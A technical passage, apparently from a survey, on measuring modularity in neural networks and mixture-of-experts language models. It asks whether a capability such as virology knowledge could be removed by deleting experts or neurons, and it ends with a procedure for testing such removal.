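$Q$ was designed for networks in which most pairs of nodes have no connection. In an ordinary neural network, every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, so an analyst has to use the strengths of the connections. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses them as follows.

1. Each neuron becomes a node. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each filter's output channel becomes a node instead.
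2. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the network's weight. For two channels, it is the sum of the absolute values in the piece of filter that connects them.
3. An algorithm called spectral clustering divides the nodes into $k$ groups, usually 12. It looks for a division with a low normalized cut, or n-cut.
4. They shuffle the weights within each layer at random, cluster the result and compute its n-cut. They repeat this 50 or 100 times and compare the trained network with its shuffles.

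The n-cut of groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of edges that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees, counted by weight. Lower is better. The two triangles have an n-cut of $1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29$, which rises to $2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5$ with the second joining edge. Dividing by $k$ gives roughly the share of edge weight that crosses a group's boundary, which is 14% in the first case and 25% in the second.

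Most of the trained image classifiers were more clusterable than chance. Simple feed-forward networks were reliably more clusterable than 98% of their shuffles when trained without $L_1$ or $L_2$ regularization (penalties on large weights). The large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, also passed this threshold. A mid-sized convolutional network passed it only if it was trained with dropout and Filan and colleagues then pruned 90% of its weights. Some of this structure seems to reflect the task. Networks that classified two images side by side and added the two labels were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than networks whose two images always showed the same class.

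The differences were small, however. In one experiment with four groups, all ten pruned networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles. Their mean n-cut was 1.84, compared with 2.04 for the shuffles, which means that about 46% of the edge weight left its group instead of 51%. The arrangement of the weights was clearly not random, but the groups are far too connected to delete one without affecting the others.

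The n-cut can also be low for uninteresting reasons. Some networks scored close to zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, so Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. They also trained small networks to have a low n-cut. Without pruning, this lowered the average from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled versions of the same networks averaged 8.14. Training had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that makes any arrangement cluster better, and the actual arrangement clustered worse than a random one. With pruning, seven of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing networks to be clusterable reduces accuracy and does not give the modules meaningful roles.

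It is unclear how well this carries over to language models, since Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. In a transformer, neurons in different blocks affect one another only through the shared hidden state. Changing the coordinates of that state changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so the graph would depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The graph also leaves out the signs of the weights and the data the network processes, so even a clear cluster may have no recognizable function.

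### Switching off clusters

The next step is to switch off each cluster and see what the network loses. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, for clusters found from the weights and for clusters found from correlations between neuron activations. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This control matters because removing any large group of neurons from an important layer damages the network.

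They measured two things. The importance of a group is the drop in overall accuracy when it is off. The class range is the largest drop for any class of image minus the smallest, so it is high when a group matters mainly for one class:

$$\text{class range} = \max_i \Delta_i - \min_i \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the drop in accuracy on class $i$. A deletable module for recognizing dogs would have a high class range.

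Clusters were often important but seldom specific to a class. In VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, disabling clusters found from the weights did more damage on average than disabling random groups of neurons. The damage also had a smaller class range, meaning it was spread more evenly over the classes. Hod and colleagues found significant evidence of class-specific clusters in almost none of their conditions. Artificial images optimized to excite a whole group usually excited real clusters more strongly than random groups, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster process related visual features, but that those features serve many classes.

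Averages and significance tests can lead to different conclusions. In ResNet18, more clusters than expected were unusually important, yet removing the typical cluster did slightly less damage than removing a random group. An auditor might still find a few interesting modules, but could not assume that the clustering divides the whole network into working parts.

Ablating one group at a time can also miss a function that two groups both hold, as in the invented eight-expert model.

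### Searching for the weights behind a function

An analyst can also start from a function and search for the weights that perform it, without assuming that they form a cluster. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber do this with learned weight masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020).

1. They freeze a trained network and attach an adjustable number to each weight, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. The probability starts at 0.9.
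2. They train only these numbers on examples of the target function, with a penalty that pushes the probability down for every weight the function doesn't need.
3. At the end, each weight is either kept unchanged or set to zero. Allowing intermediate values would let the training build a new function by rescaling the weights.
4. The kept weights are the module. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and keeps all the others.

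The overlap between two masks $A$ and $B$ can be divided by their union, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, or by the size of the smaller mask, $|A \cap B| / \min(|A|, |B|)$. The second measure is needed when the masks differ in size. In a network trained to add and multiply, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight had also been used for multiplication, the first measure would have been only $1/3.8 \approx 0.26$, while the second would have been 1.

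The experiment most relevant to deletion tested whether a network reuses one module when it has to perform the same operation twice. The networks received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100. A single addition module could have computed both sums. Csordás and colleagues tried a feed-forward network, which processed one pair at a time, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with no fixed schedule for computing the two sums.

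| Weights kept | LSTM: $a+b$ | LSTM: $c+d$ | Feed-forward: $a+b$ | Feed-forward: $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% | 20% | 94% |

On a task where guessing would score 1%, the networks learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a shared module is hard to learn because the weights that would carry data to it also transform the data.

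This makes removal more selective but less complete. A developer who located "addition" using examples of $a+b$ and deleted it would see the score on that test collapse, but the model would still add $c$ and $d$ perfectly. Similarly, a language model might keep its knowledge of virology in another language or type of document.

Csordás and colleagues also trained masks on easy problems from a mathematics dataset and tested the remaining weights on hard problems of the same type. Accuracy fell, so the network had used weights for the hard problems that it did not need for the easy ones, although the same rules applied to both. A module located using easy problems can therefore leave out weights that matter for hard ones, which are the problems a developer cares most about when removing a dangerous capability.

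In convolutional image classifiers, the masks also revealed weights that served a single class. When a mask trained on every class except one removed the weights that only the missing class needed, accuracy dropped sharply on that class and only slightly on the others. Hod and colleagues found hardly any class-specific clusters, but they grouped whole neurons by their connections or correlations, while a mask selects individual weights by their effect on the task. The two findings are compatible because two classes can share a neuron and still use different weights leading into it. Starting from a function, as masking does, seems better suited to finding something to delete, though it requires examples of that function.

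A mask can also perform well on a network that has learned nothing, because an optimizer with enough weights to choose from can find a good subnetwork even among random weights. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, checked for this and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. Without this control, a mask's good performance might be due more to the search than to what the network learned.

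### How much separation is enough

Béna and Goodman connected the structural and functional measures by setting the structure and then measuring the function. In their 2021 experiments, each of two modules had 100 neurons and received its own handwritten digit. They measured specialization in three ways: how well a new output layer could identify each digit from a module, what share of a learned mask for each digit fell inside the module, and how strongly the module's activity correlated between inputs that shared a digit.

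For the first and third measures, specialization began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. At that level, the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules, or fewer than 100 in each direction. The threshold was lower with masks, where specialization rose substantially at a $Q$ of about 0.4, with 11% of the connections. So a network can have a $Q$ of 0.35, which many analysts would consider clearly modular, and show little or no specialization on any of the measures.

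In the first measure, probing, retraining the full output layer gave excellent accuracy even when the module's internal weights were random, because the module's activity still contained most of the original image. Accuracy depended on what the module had computed only when the signal passed through a bottleneck of five neurons. The same problem arises in language models, where a probe may detect virology information in a part that only passes it along.

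Béna and Goodman (2025) found conditions other than sparse connections that affect specialization. Modules specialized less when they received the same inputs and when the two digits tended to be equal. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules specialized once neither was large enough to recognize both digits alone. If this holds more widely, subjects that often appear together, such as virology and immunology, should be harder to separate, especially in a model with spare capacity.

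Specialization also changed while the network processed a single input, dropping as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate. A single average score for a module can therefore hide that it is specialized early on and later shares its function with other modules.

### Measures for mixture-of-experts models

In an MoE model, each expert is already a candidate module, and the router's choices show which experts each token used. Analysts can therefore measure how much expert use differs between domains (subjects or types of text) without clustering anything first.

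**Routing overlap** compares the experts that two domains use. If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets of experts associated with domains $a$ and $b$, the usual measure is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

The result depends on the rule for including an expert. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) includes an expert in an image class's set if the expert processes at least a set number of image patches in 60% or more of that class's images. A looser rule produces larger sets, which overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 32 experts out of 128 have an expected overlap of 8 and a Jaccard similarity of about 0.14. For two random sets of 96, the similarity is about 0.6. Some classes also use experts that nearly every other class uses. The paper therefore converts $J$ into a score that is positive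 only if two classes share more experts with each other than they typically share with other classes.

There may be no natural threshold for deciding which experts belong to a module. When the same paper used a different score to select experts for mathematics, medicine and satellite images in a vision-language model, the number selected fell smoothly as the threshold rose. A clean module would have produced a plateau, with the same experts selected over a range of thresholds.

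**Routing entropy** measures how widely a domain's tokens spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the domain's expert selections that go to expert $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With four experts, a domain's routing entropy is 2 bits if it uses them all equally and 0 if it uses only one. Low entropy means that a domain is concentrated in a few experts, but other domains may use the same ones. Mathematics and cooking, for example, could both have an entropy of 0 by using the same expert. A domain's entropy also differs from the entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token. A router can give one expert a probability of 1 for every token and still send a domain's tokens to all the experts equally often.

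Some measures describe a single expert. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares Hebrew with English using

$$\mathrm{LSI}_i = \frac{a_i^{\mathrm{he}} - a_i^{\mathrm{en}}}{a_i^{\mathrm{he}} + a_i^{\mathrm{en}}}$$

where each $a_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ on tokens of that language. Above 0.1, the paper classes the expert as specialized in Hebrew. It also repeats the analysis with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 to check that the trends hold. An expert reaches 0.1 if its average probability is just 22% higher on Hebrew than on English. That is a reasonable way to track trends, but an expert that barely passes is nearly as involved in English, so deleting it would fail the selectivity requirement.

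Routing measures can also reflect vocabulary rather than subject. A router that sorted tokens only by spelling would separate virology from cooking, because the two use different words. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues control for this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They compare how a model routes pairs of sentences that contain the same word, used in the same sense or in different senses. They also keep the sentence fixed and replace the word with one that has a similar or a different meaning.

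An analyst can know which tokens an expert receives without knowing what the expert does with them, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores the two separately. It sorts the vocabulary into clusters, calculates how an expert's tokens are distributed over them, and measures how far that distribution diverges from the layer's average. The score for routing specialization uses the tokens the expert receives, while the score for functional specialization uses the tokens that its output makes more likely as the next word. Without the layer's average as a baseline, any expert that handled many common words would appear to specialize in them.

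The **Semantic Specialization Index** is meant to measure specialization in meaning more directly. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) builds the index on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, so the index can measure how far experts specialize in concepts instead of particular words. Specialization did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text, so a developer can't assume that a stronger model, or a later version of the same one, will have cleaner modules. The index also depends on how well the autoencoder's features capture the subject of interest. Even a perfect score would not show whether other experts could take over if the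 specialized ones were removed.

An analyst has to change which experts run to find out what they can do. *Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) defines experts as specialized if, for each input, a small set of them still gives the right answer when the others are set to zero. This tests function directly, but it tests only whether the set is sufficient. The set may also differ for every input, and then there is no fixed module to delete.

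### From scores to the four requirements

Each of the four requirements for a safety use needs different evidence, and these measures cover them unevenly.

| Requirement | Relevant measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Inverted masks, or switching off several candidate groups together | Copies that only untested kinds of input would reveal |
| Selectivity | Damage to other tasks when the module is off; overlap between masks or between sets of experts | Capabilities missing from the tests |
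| Durability | None | All of them leave the remaining weights as they are |
| Stability | Any of them, repeated on new inputs and later versions of the model | Inputs and updates that nobody has tried yet |

The table omits $Q$ and n-cut because they measure structure, and structure alone establishes none of the four. They are still useful for suggesting where to look. Routing overlap is somewhat more informative, but low overlap between virology and other subjects is evidence of selectivity only to the extent that the experts' outputs affect the model's output. Routing overlap also leaves out the attention weights and shared experts, which process every token.

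Combining the measures into one number would not help much, because a good result on one requirement cannot make up for a bad result on another. The LSTM that learned addition twice had a highly selective module for $a+b$, but the module was incomplete, and making it more selective would not have changed that. Most of the scores also compare a group with a random one, or a network with shuffled versions of itself, so a good score shows only that the group is not arbitrary. Completeness depends on what the rest of the network can do, so a developer has to test it by removing the group and trying hard to recover the capability.

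## What experts in standard mixture-of-experts models specialize in

A developer can easily delete an expert by setting the router never to choose it, and the rest of the model still runs. If a few experts in each layer held a model's knowledge of virology, deleting them would remove that knowledge from existing MoE models without retraining. Researchers disagree about whether standard models, which use ordinary routing and load balancing, have such experts. After examining many of the same models, different researchers have concluded that experts specialize in subjects, in particular words, in small operations such as closing brackets, or in nothing that a person would recognize.

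### Words or subjects

Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), Mixtral's developers were surprised to find no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it.

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng et al., 2024) found that its model assigned tokens to experts based more on the token itself than on the topic of the text. The model had 32 experts per layer, and text from different sources spread almost evenly over them. Expert 21 received somewhat more code than the others because it received equals signs and line breaks, which are common in code. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whichever word it ended. One expert received "can", "will" and "would", and another received "have", "has" and "had". If experts generally work like this,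 deleting the ones that virology texts use most would remove the processing of certain word fragments in texts on every subject.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, got a different result from a third model, which they trained with 64 experts per layer. Each token uses eight of them, so equal use would send 12.5% of a subject's tokens to each expert. In the first layer, one expert received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers on arXiv. General web text spread much more evenly, which is the aim of load balancing. When they ran the same analysis on Mixtral, every kind of text stayed close to equal use. They suspect this is because Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense model, a method called upcycling. Xue and colleagues suggest the same reason for Mixtral's weak specialization in words. The best-known negative result may therefore reflect Mixtral's unusual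 start more than a general property of MoE models.

But OLMoE's specialization in subjects is hard to separate from specialization in words. Muennighoff and colleagues also calculated what share of each token's occurrences went to each expert. In one layer, one expert processed most occurrences of "God", "pray" and "Quran", another processed the names of countries and regions, and a third processed words for family members. The third was also among the most used experts on books, where words for family members are common. They conclude that the two kinds of specialization are closely linked, since each subject has its own vocabulary.

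In more recent models, context does affect which experts process a word. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, and later layers used increasingly different ones. They attribute the opposite finding in OpenMoE to too little training.

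### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain both kinds of specialization by the way routers work. The router multiplies a token's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get one score per expert. For any two tokens,

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\| \, \|h_i - h_j\|$$

where $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference. They prove a tighter version that gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states actually vary. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. If virology texts share experts, this is because earlier layers have already given them similar hidden states.

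Similar router scores do not imply similar hidden states. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the router used only the first. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ would get identical scores, however different their meanings. In all five models that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores. An expert that processes virology may therefore also process text that the model represents quite differently.

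Two of their experiments bear on how a developer should look for a module. In the first, they took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and recorded which experts MoE models used on each text. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts. That is about as much as one model's solutions to two different problems shared, so the way a solution was written affected routing about as much as its content. (All the texts were mathematics, so this doesn't show that mathematics and virology share 60% of their experts.)

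The second experiment compared prompts with the answers that followed. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%. The error rose substantially once the text included the model's answers, because the discarded experts were important for producing them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect the cause is the fixed format this model uses to begin its answers. A model that does not write out its reasoning showed no comparable effect. Still, a developer who recorded routing only on questions about viruses could miss the experts needed to answer them.

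### Experts that serve every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates every subject. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing weight. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains. From these candidates, they chose the experts with the best combinations of high rank and consistency across domains.

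The committees had two to five experts each in the layers described in detail. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. Across pairs of domains, the sets of top experts had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in each of the three models studied.

These figures probably overstate how much subjects share experts. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all end with the same few words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the hidden states there will be similar and the router will choose similar experts whatever the subject. In one layer of OLMoE, one of the three models, the committee had only three experts but received 44% of the weight. Muennighoff and colleagues, who counted all tokens, found no such concentration on general web text.

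Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked it in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late layer. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3%. They didn't test blocking other experts, so we can't tell whether blocking the committee does more damage. But the result shows that removing a few frequently used experts can stop a model from answering, which a careless developer might mistake for successful removal of knowledge.

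*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain expert as one that the router chooses more often for one domain than for others, but not exclusively. It defines a driver expert as one whose disturbance strongly affects performance in the domain. It would therefore be a mistake to delete the experts that virology texts use most without checking what else uses them. A developer who wants to delete experts needs ones that meet both definitions and do little else.

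### Describing what an expert does

*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts specialize in narrow tasks, which may occur mainly in one subject. It uses one language model to write labels describing experts at scale and another to test those labels.

1. For each expert $E_i$, it finds the 20 passages in which the expert has the largest effect on the hidden state of any single token. The size of the effect is $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$, the routing weight times the length of the expert's output.
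2. It also finds the three tokens whose probability the expert's output raises most at those points.
3. A language model reads both and writes a one-sentence label.
4. A second model receives the label, ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts in the same layer were active, and decides which passages fit.

The test score is $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen passages that are correct) and recall (the share of correct passages that the second model chose). Most experts scored above 0.8. The labels include closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), the administrative geography of Iran, and patent and legal text. One expert in an early layer of OLMoE completes chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine". Virology texts would certainly activate it, but so would any text about medicines.

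A second test checked whether the labels predict an expert's influence on the output. A language model wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE, based only on their labels. Each sentence contained a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more likely. The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it at all in 80% of cases.

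The routing and functional specialization scores in *The Expert Strikes Back*, which compare an expert's mix of vocabulary clusters with the layer's average, need no labels. Both use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_c P_c \log_2 \frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q_c \log_2 \frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P+Q)$$

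Here $P_c$ and $Q_c$ are the shares of cluster $c$ for the expert and for the layer. If half a layer's tokens are scientific and an expert receives only scientific ones, its score is 0.31. If the scientific cluster is then split into two equal halves, biology and physics, the score rises to 0.55 for an expert that receives only biology but stays at 0.31 for one that receives both equally. A large rise with finer clusters is therefore evidence of narrow specialization.

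In the later layers of OLMoE, the divergence score for the tokens that experts promote was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. This is more consistent with experts specializing in narrow tasks than in broad subjects. However, splitting clusters can never lower the divergence, so only the size of the gap is informative.

The labels are less complete than their scores suggest. Answering "yes" for every passage gives an $F_1$ of 0.67 when half the passages are correct, but only 0.26 when 15 out of 100 are. Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method with the lower proportion and required a closer match with the label. The method averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. *The Expert Strikes Back* also selected passages where the expert's effects were strongest, while Lasy and colleagues tested when the router selects the expert at all. Both results can be right if an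 expert has one prominent task and many lesser ones. Deleting such an expert would remove all of these tasks, and an auditor who relied on its label would overlook most of them.

### Several unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics, which they call superposed specialization. There are far more narrow topics than experts, so topics have to share experts. As with features that share neurons in superposition, topics interfere less if they seldom occur together, so the router does better to combine unrelated topics than to combine similar ones into a medical or legal expert.

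They tested this with the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. Twenty features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both medical conditions and electronic components, and another to both C programming instructions and herbs and spices.

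Lasy and colleagues assume that, on the rival view that experts cover coherent subjects, each expert would cover a single cluster. This is a demanding standard, since with 50 clusters a broad subject such as medicine might well occupy several. The averages are also clearly below the random figure, so experts have some thematic coherence. But the paired topics above have no obvious connection, which makes the side effects of deleting an expert hard to predict. A developer who removed an expert for its medical content would probably check the model for damage in chemistry and biology, but might not think to check electronics.

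### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reconciliation. It found that subjects do have their own neurons, but that these neurons are inside experts that also serve other subjects. The study tested six models on nine sets of text. Eight sets covered ordinary conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth was code. Each set had 128 documents, half for finding important neurons and half for checking them.

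They scored neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on a set of text $D$ by the total size of its contributions to the layer's output:

$$I_i^e(D) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \left[\, p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t) \,\right]^2} \;\; \|w_i^e\|$$

Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight (zero if the router did not choose the expert), and $\|w_i^e\|$ is the length of the neuron's output vector, which holds the weights through which it affects the output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on each of two tokens, its expert's routing weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and its output vector has length 3. Its score is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \times 3 \approx 3.4$. To score above zero, a neuron must be active on a token that the router sends to its expert, and it must be able to change the output.

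In each layer, Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each set of text. Depending on the model, selections from two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%, and selections from different kinds overlapped by 15–24%, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

They then looked at how the neurons were distributed across experts. They called a neuron exclusive if it was among the top neurons for only one of the nine sets, and an expert enriched for a set if that set was overrepresented among the expert's exclusive neurons. For example, if 40 of an expert's 100 exclusive neurons belong to medicine, but medicine accounts for only 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons, medicine is overrepresented fourfold in that expert.

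| Model | Experts per layer | Overlap, same kind of text | Overlap, different kinds | Experts enriched for a given set | Share of its exclusive neurons they hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 66% | 20% | 14% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 66% | 19% | 13% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64 | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% |
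| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% |

Routing alone can't explain these overlaps. If the two samples had used the same number of neurons from each expert, but chosen at random, the overlap in Qwen3 would have been 38% instead of 66%. Vocabulary can't fully explain them either. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample. In OLMoE, the overlap between different kinds of text doubled to 48%, so the words account for some of the sharing. But across the six models, the gap between same and different kinds of text kept 74–91% of its original size. The models use different neurons for the same word in different subjects, which would not be expected if routing depended only on the word.

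To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10% of neurons for one set of text and ran benchmarks in the same area. Without the code neurons, no model scored above 0.4% on two programming tests, although some had scored over 90% before. With either set of mathematics neurons removed, none scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than about 16 points.

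Results were weaker for medicine, the closest of these areas to virology. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 5 to 38 points in five of the six models. Accuracy rose in the other model because the removal changed which answer it tended to give.

The experiment shows that the neurons are necessary, but it is weak evidence that they are selective. Zhou and colleagues scored each damaged model only on matching tests, so a score of zero at programming could also come from a model that could no longer write coherent text. Many of the neurons they removed were also important for other subjects.

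### Load balancing, expert size and training stage

Load balancing causes some of the mixing, especially when developers apply it to small batches. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe why with a simple model in which each hidden state in a batch is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share and a part $\xi_i$ of its own:

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

The shared part adds $P\mu$ to every token's scores. If $P\mu$ is higher for some experts than for others, tokens across the batch concentrate on those experts and the load-balancing loss goes up. Minimizing a simplified version of this loss provably makes $P\mu$ nearly the same for every expert. Adding the same number to every score does not change which experts score highest, so the shared part stops affecting the choice.

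When a batch mixes many subjects, the shared part is whatever all text has in common, and suppressing it does no harm. But when a batch consists of a few virology papers, the shared part includes the subject itself, so the router is under pressure to suppress the information that would send virology text to a few experts. This pressure competes with the pressure to predict text well, so the effect is only partial. The router in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, suppressed the shared direction. The router in a model trained without such a loss did not, but the two models also differed in other ways.

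Routing larger units of text may help experts specialize by topic. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes an earlier study by Fan and colleagues in which choosing experts for each token often led them to specialize in shallow grammatical features, while choosing them once for a whole passage encouraged them to specialize in topics.

More and smaller experts might also help, since eight experts can't each have a narrow topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well the single best neuron could detect each of 58 concepts in 12 models. Neurons in MoE models did better than neurons in dense ones, and models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token did best. The comparison favours MoE models somewhat, because it takes the best result from any expert and tests each expert only on tokens the router sent to it.

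Cleaner neurons also don't necessarily mean cleaner experts. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the enriched experts hold 83% of the exclusive neurons both in GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 64 experts per layer, and in Qwen3.6, which has 256 much smaller ones. The models also differ in training data and much else, so this isn't a controlled test of expert size.

Specialization also develops at different speeds in experts and in neurons. Xue and colleagues found that routing settled very early in training and hardly changed even when they cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20%. Zhou and colleagues found that neurons kept changing for much longer. Between successive checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the median correlation was 0.99 for the ranking of experts by importance and 0.94 for the ranking of neurons. These small changes added up, and the correlation between neuron rankings at the first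 and last checkpoints was only 0.34. What an expert contains can therefore change a lot even when routing is stable.

Most later training changes the neuron rankings much less. The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. The median correlation between the rankings before and after this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in another model, Instella. The rankings barely changed after that. A map of a base model would therefore need rechecking after fine-tuning, but might then stay accurate through the remaining stages.

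### What deleting a subject's experts would do

Zhou and colleagues did not delete the enriched experts, but their averages for Qwen3 allow a rough estimate of the effect of deletion. No experiment has confirmed the estimate below.

Deleting experts would probably not remove a capability completely. The enriched experts, about 21 of the 128 in each layer, hold 83% of the neurons exclusive to one set of text, so deleting them would leave 17% behind. Exclusive neurons are also only 38% of the set's top neurons. The rest are important for at least one other set too, though sometimes the only other set covers the same subject in another format. A developer could instead delete the experts with the most top neurons of any kind, but the 13 highest-ranked hold only 67% of them. Nobody knows whether the remaining neurons could support the capability by themselves or after a little retraining. Deleting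 experts would also leave the attention weights unchanged.

Selectivity looks worse. Deleting the enriched experts would remove about 15,900 of the 98,304 expert neurons in each layer of Qwen3, and only about 1,900 of those, or one in eight, would be exclusive to the target. The router makes 384 expert selections per token, eight in each of 48 layers. About 40% of these go to enriched experts on the target text and 14% on other text, so deletion would change about 54 selections per token even on unrelated subjects. Enriched experts are 16% of the total, so they are selected on other text almost as often as they would be if selections were spread evenly across all experts. This fits the sharp drop in performance when standard models keep only a few of their experts.

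Deleting individual neurons would avoid some of this damage, but it takes more work than deleting whole experts, and so loses the convenience that made experts attractive.

Two samples of the same kind of text lead to largely the same neurons being selected, but the overlap drops sharply when the format changes. Averaged over the six models and several selection sizes, two samples of free text shared 61% of their top neurons and two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67%, while free text and multiple-choice questions in the same area shared only 35%.

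The deletion experiments show that the format of the text used to choose neurons can matter. Qwen3.5 scored 84% on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. After Zhou and colleagues removed the top neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions, it scored 37%. After they removed the same number chosen with Chinese free text, it still scored 77%. In mathematics the format hardly mattered, because removing either set of neurons ruined performance. A developer who used exam questions to locate virology neurons could not know in advance whether the format would matter, and might leave the model able to write out a laboratory procedure.

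## Testing whether a capability has been removed

A low score after a deletion can mean that the capability is gone, that the deletion damaged the whole model, or that the knowledge is still in the weights and the model fails only on the kind of question tested. A developer who claims to have removed a capability should be able to rule out the last two explanations. The procedure below does this about as well as current methods allow.

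1. Choose the target and its closest wanted neighbours before deleting anything. Damage is likely to fall hardest on related subjects, and an average over many subjects would hide it.
2. Ablate the part, then measure the target and the neighbours.
3. Ablate several random parts of the same size from the same layers. Only the loss beyond this level suggests that the developer found the right part.
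4. Compare the result with a model that never trained on the material. Such a model still gets some answers right by guessing or from general knowledge, so its score is a realistic floor.
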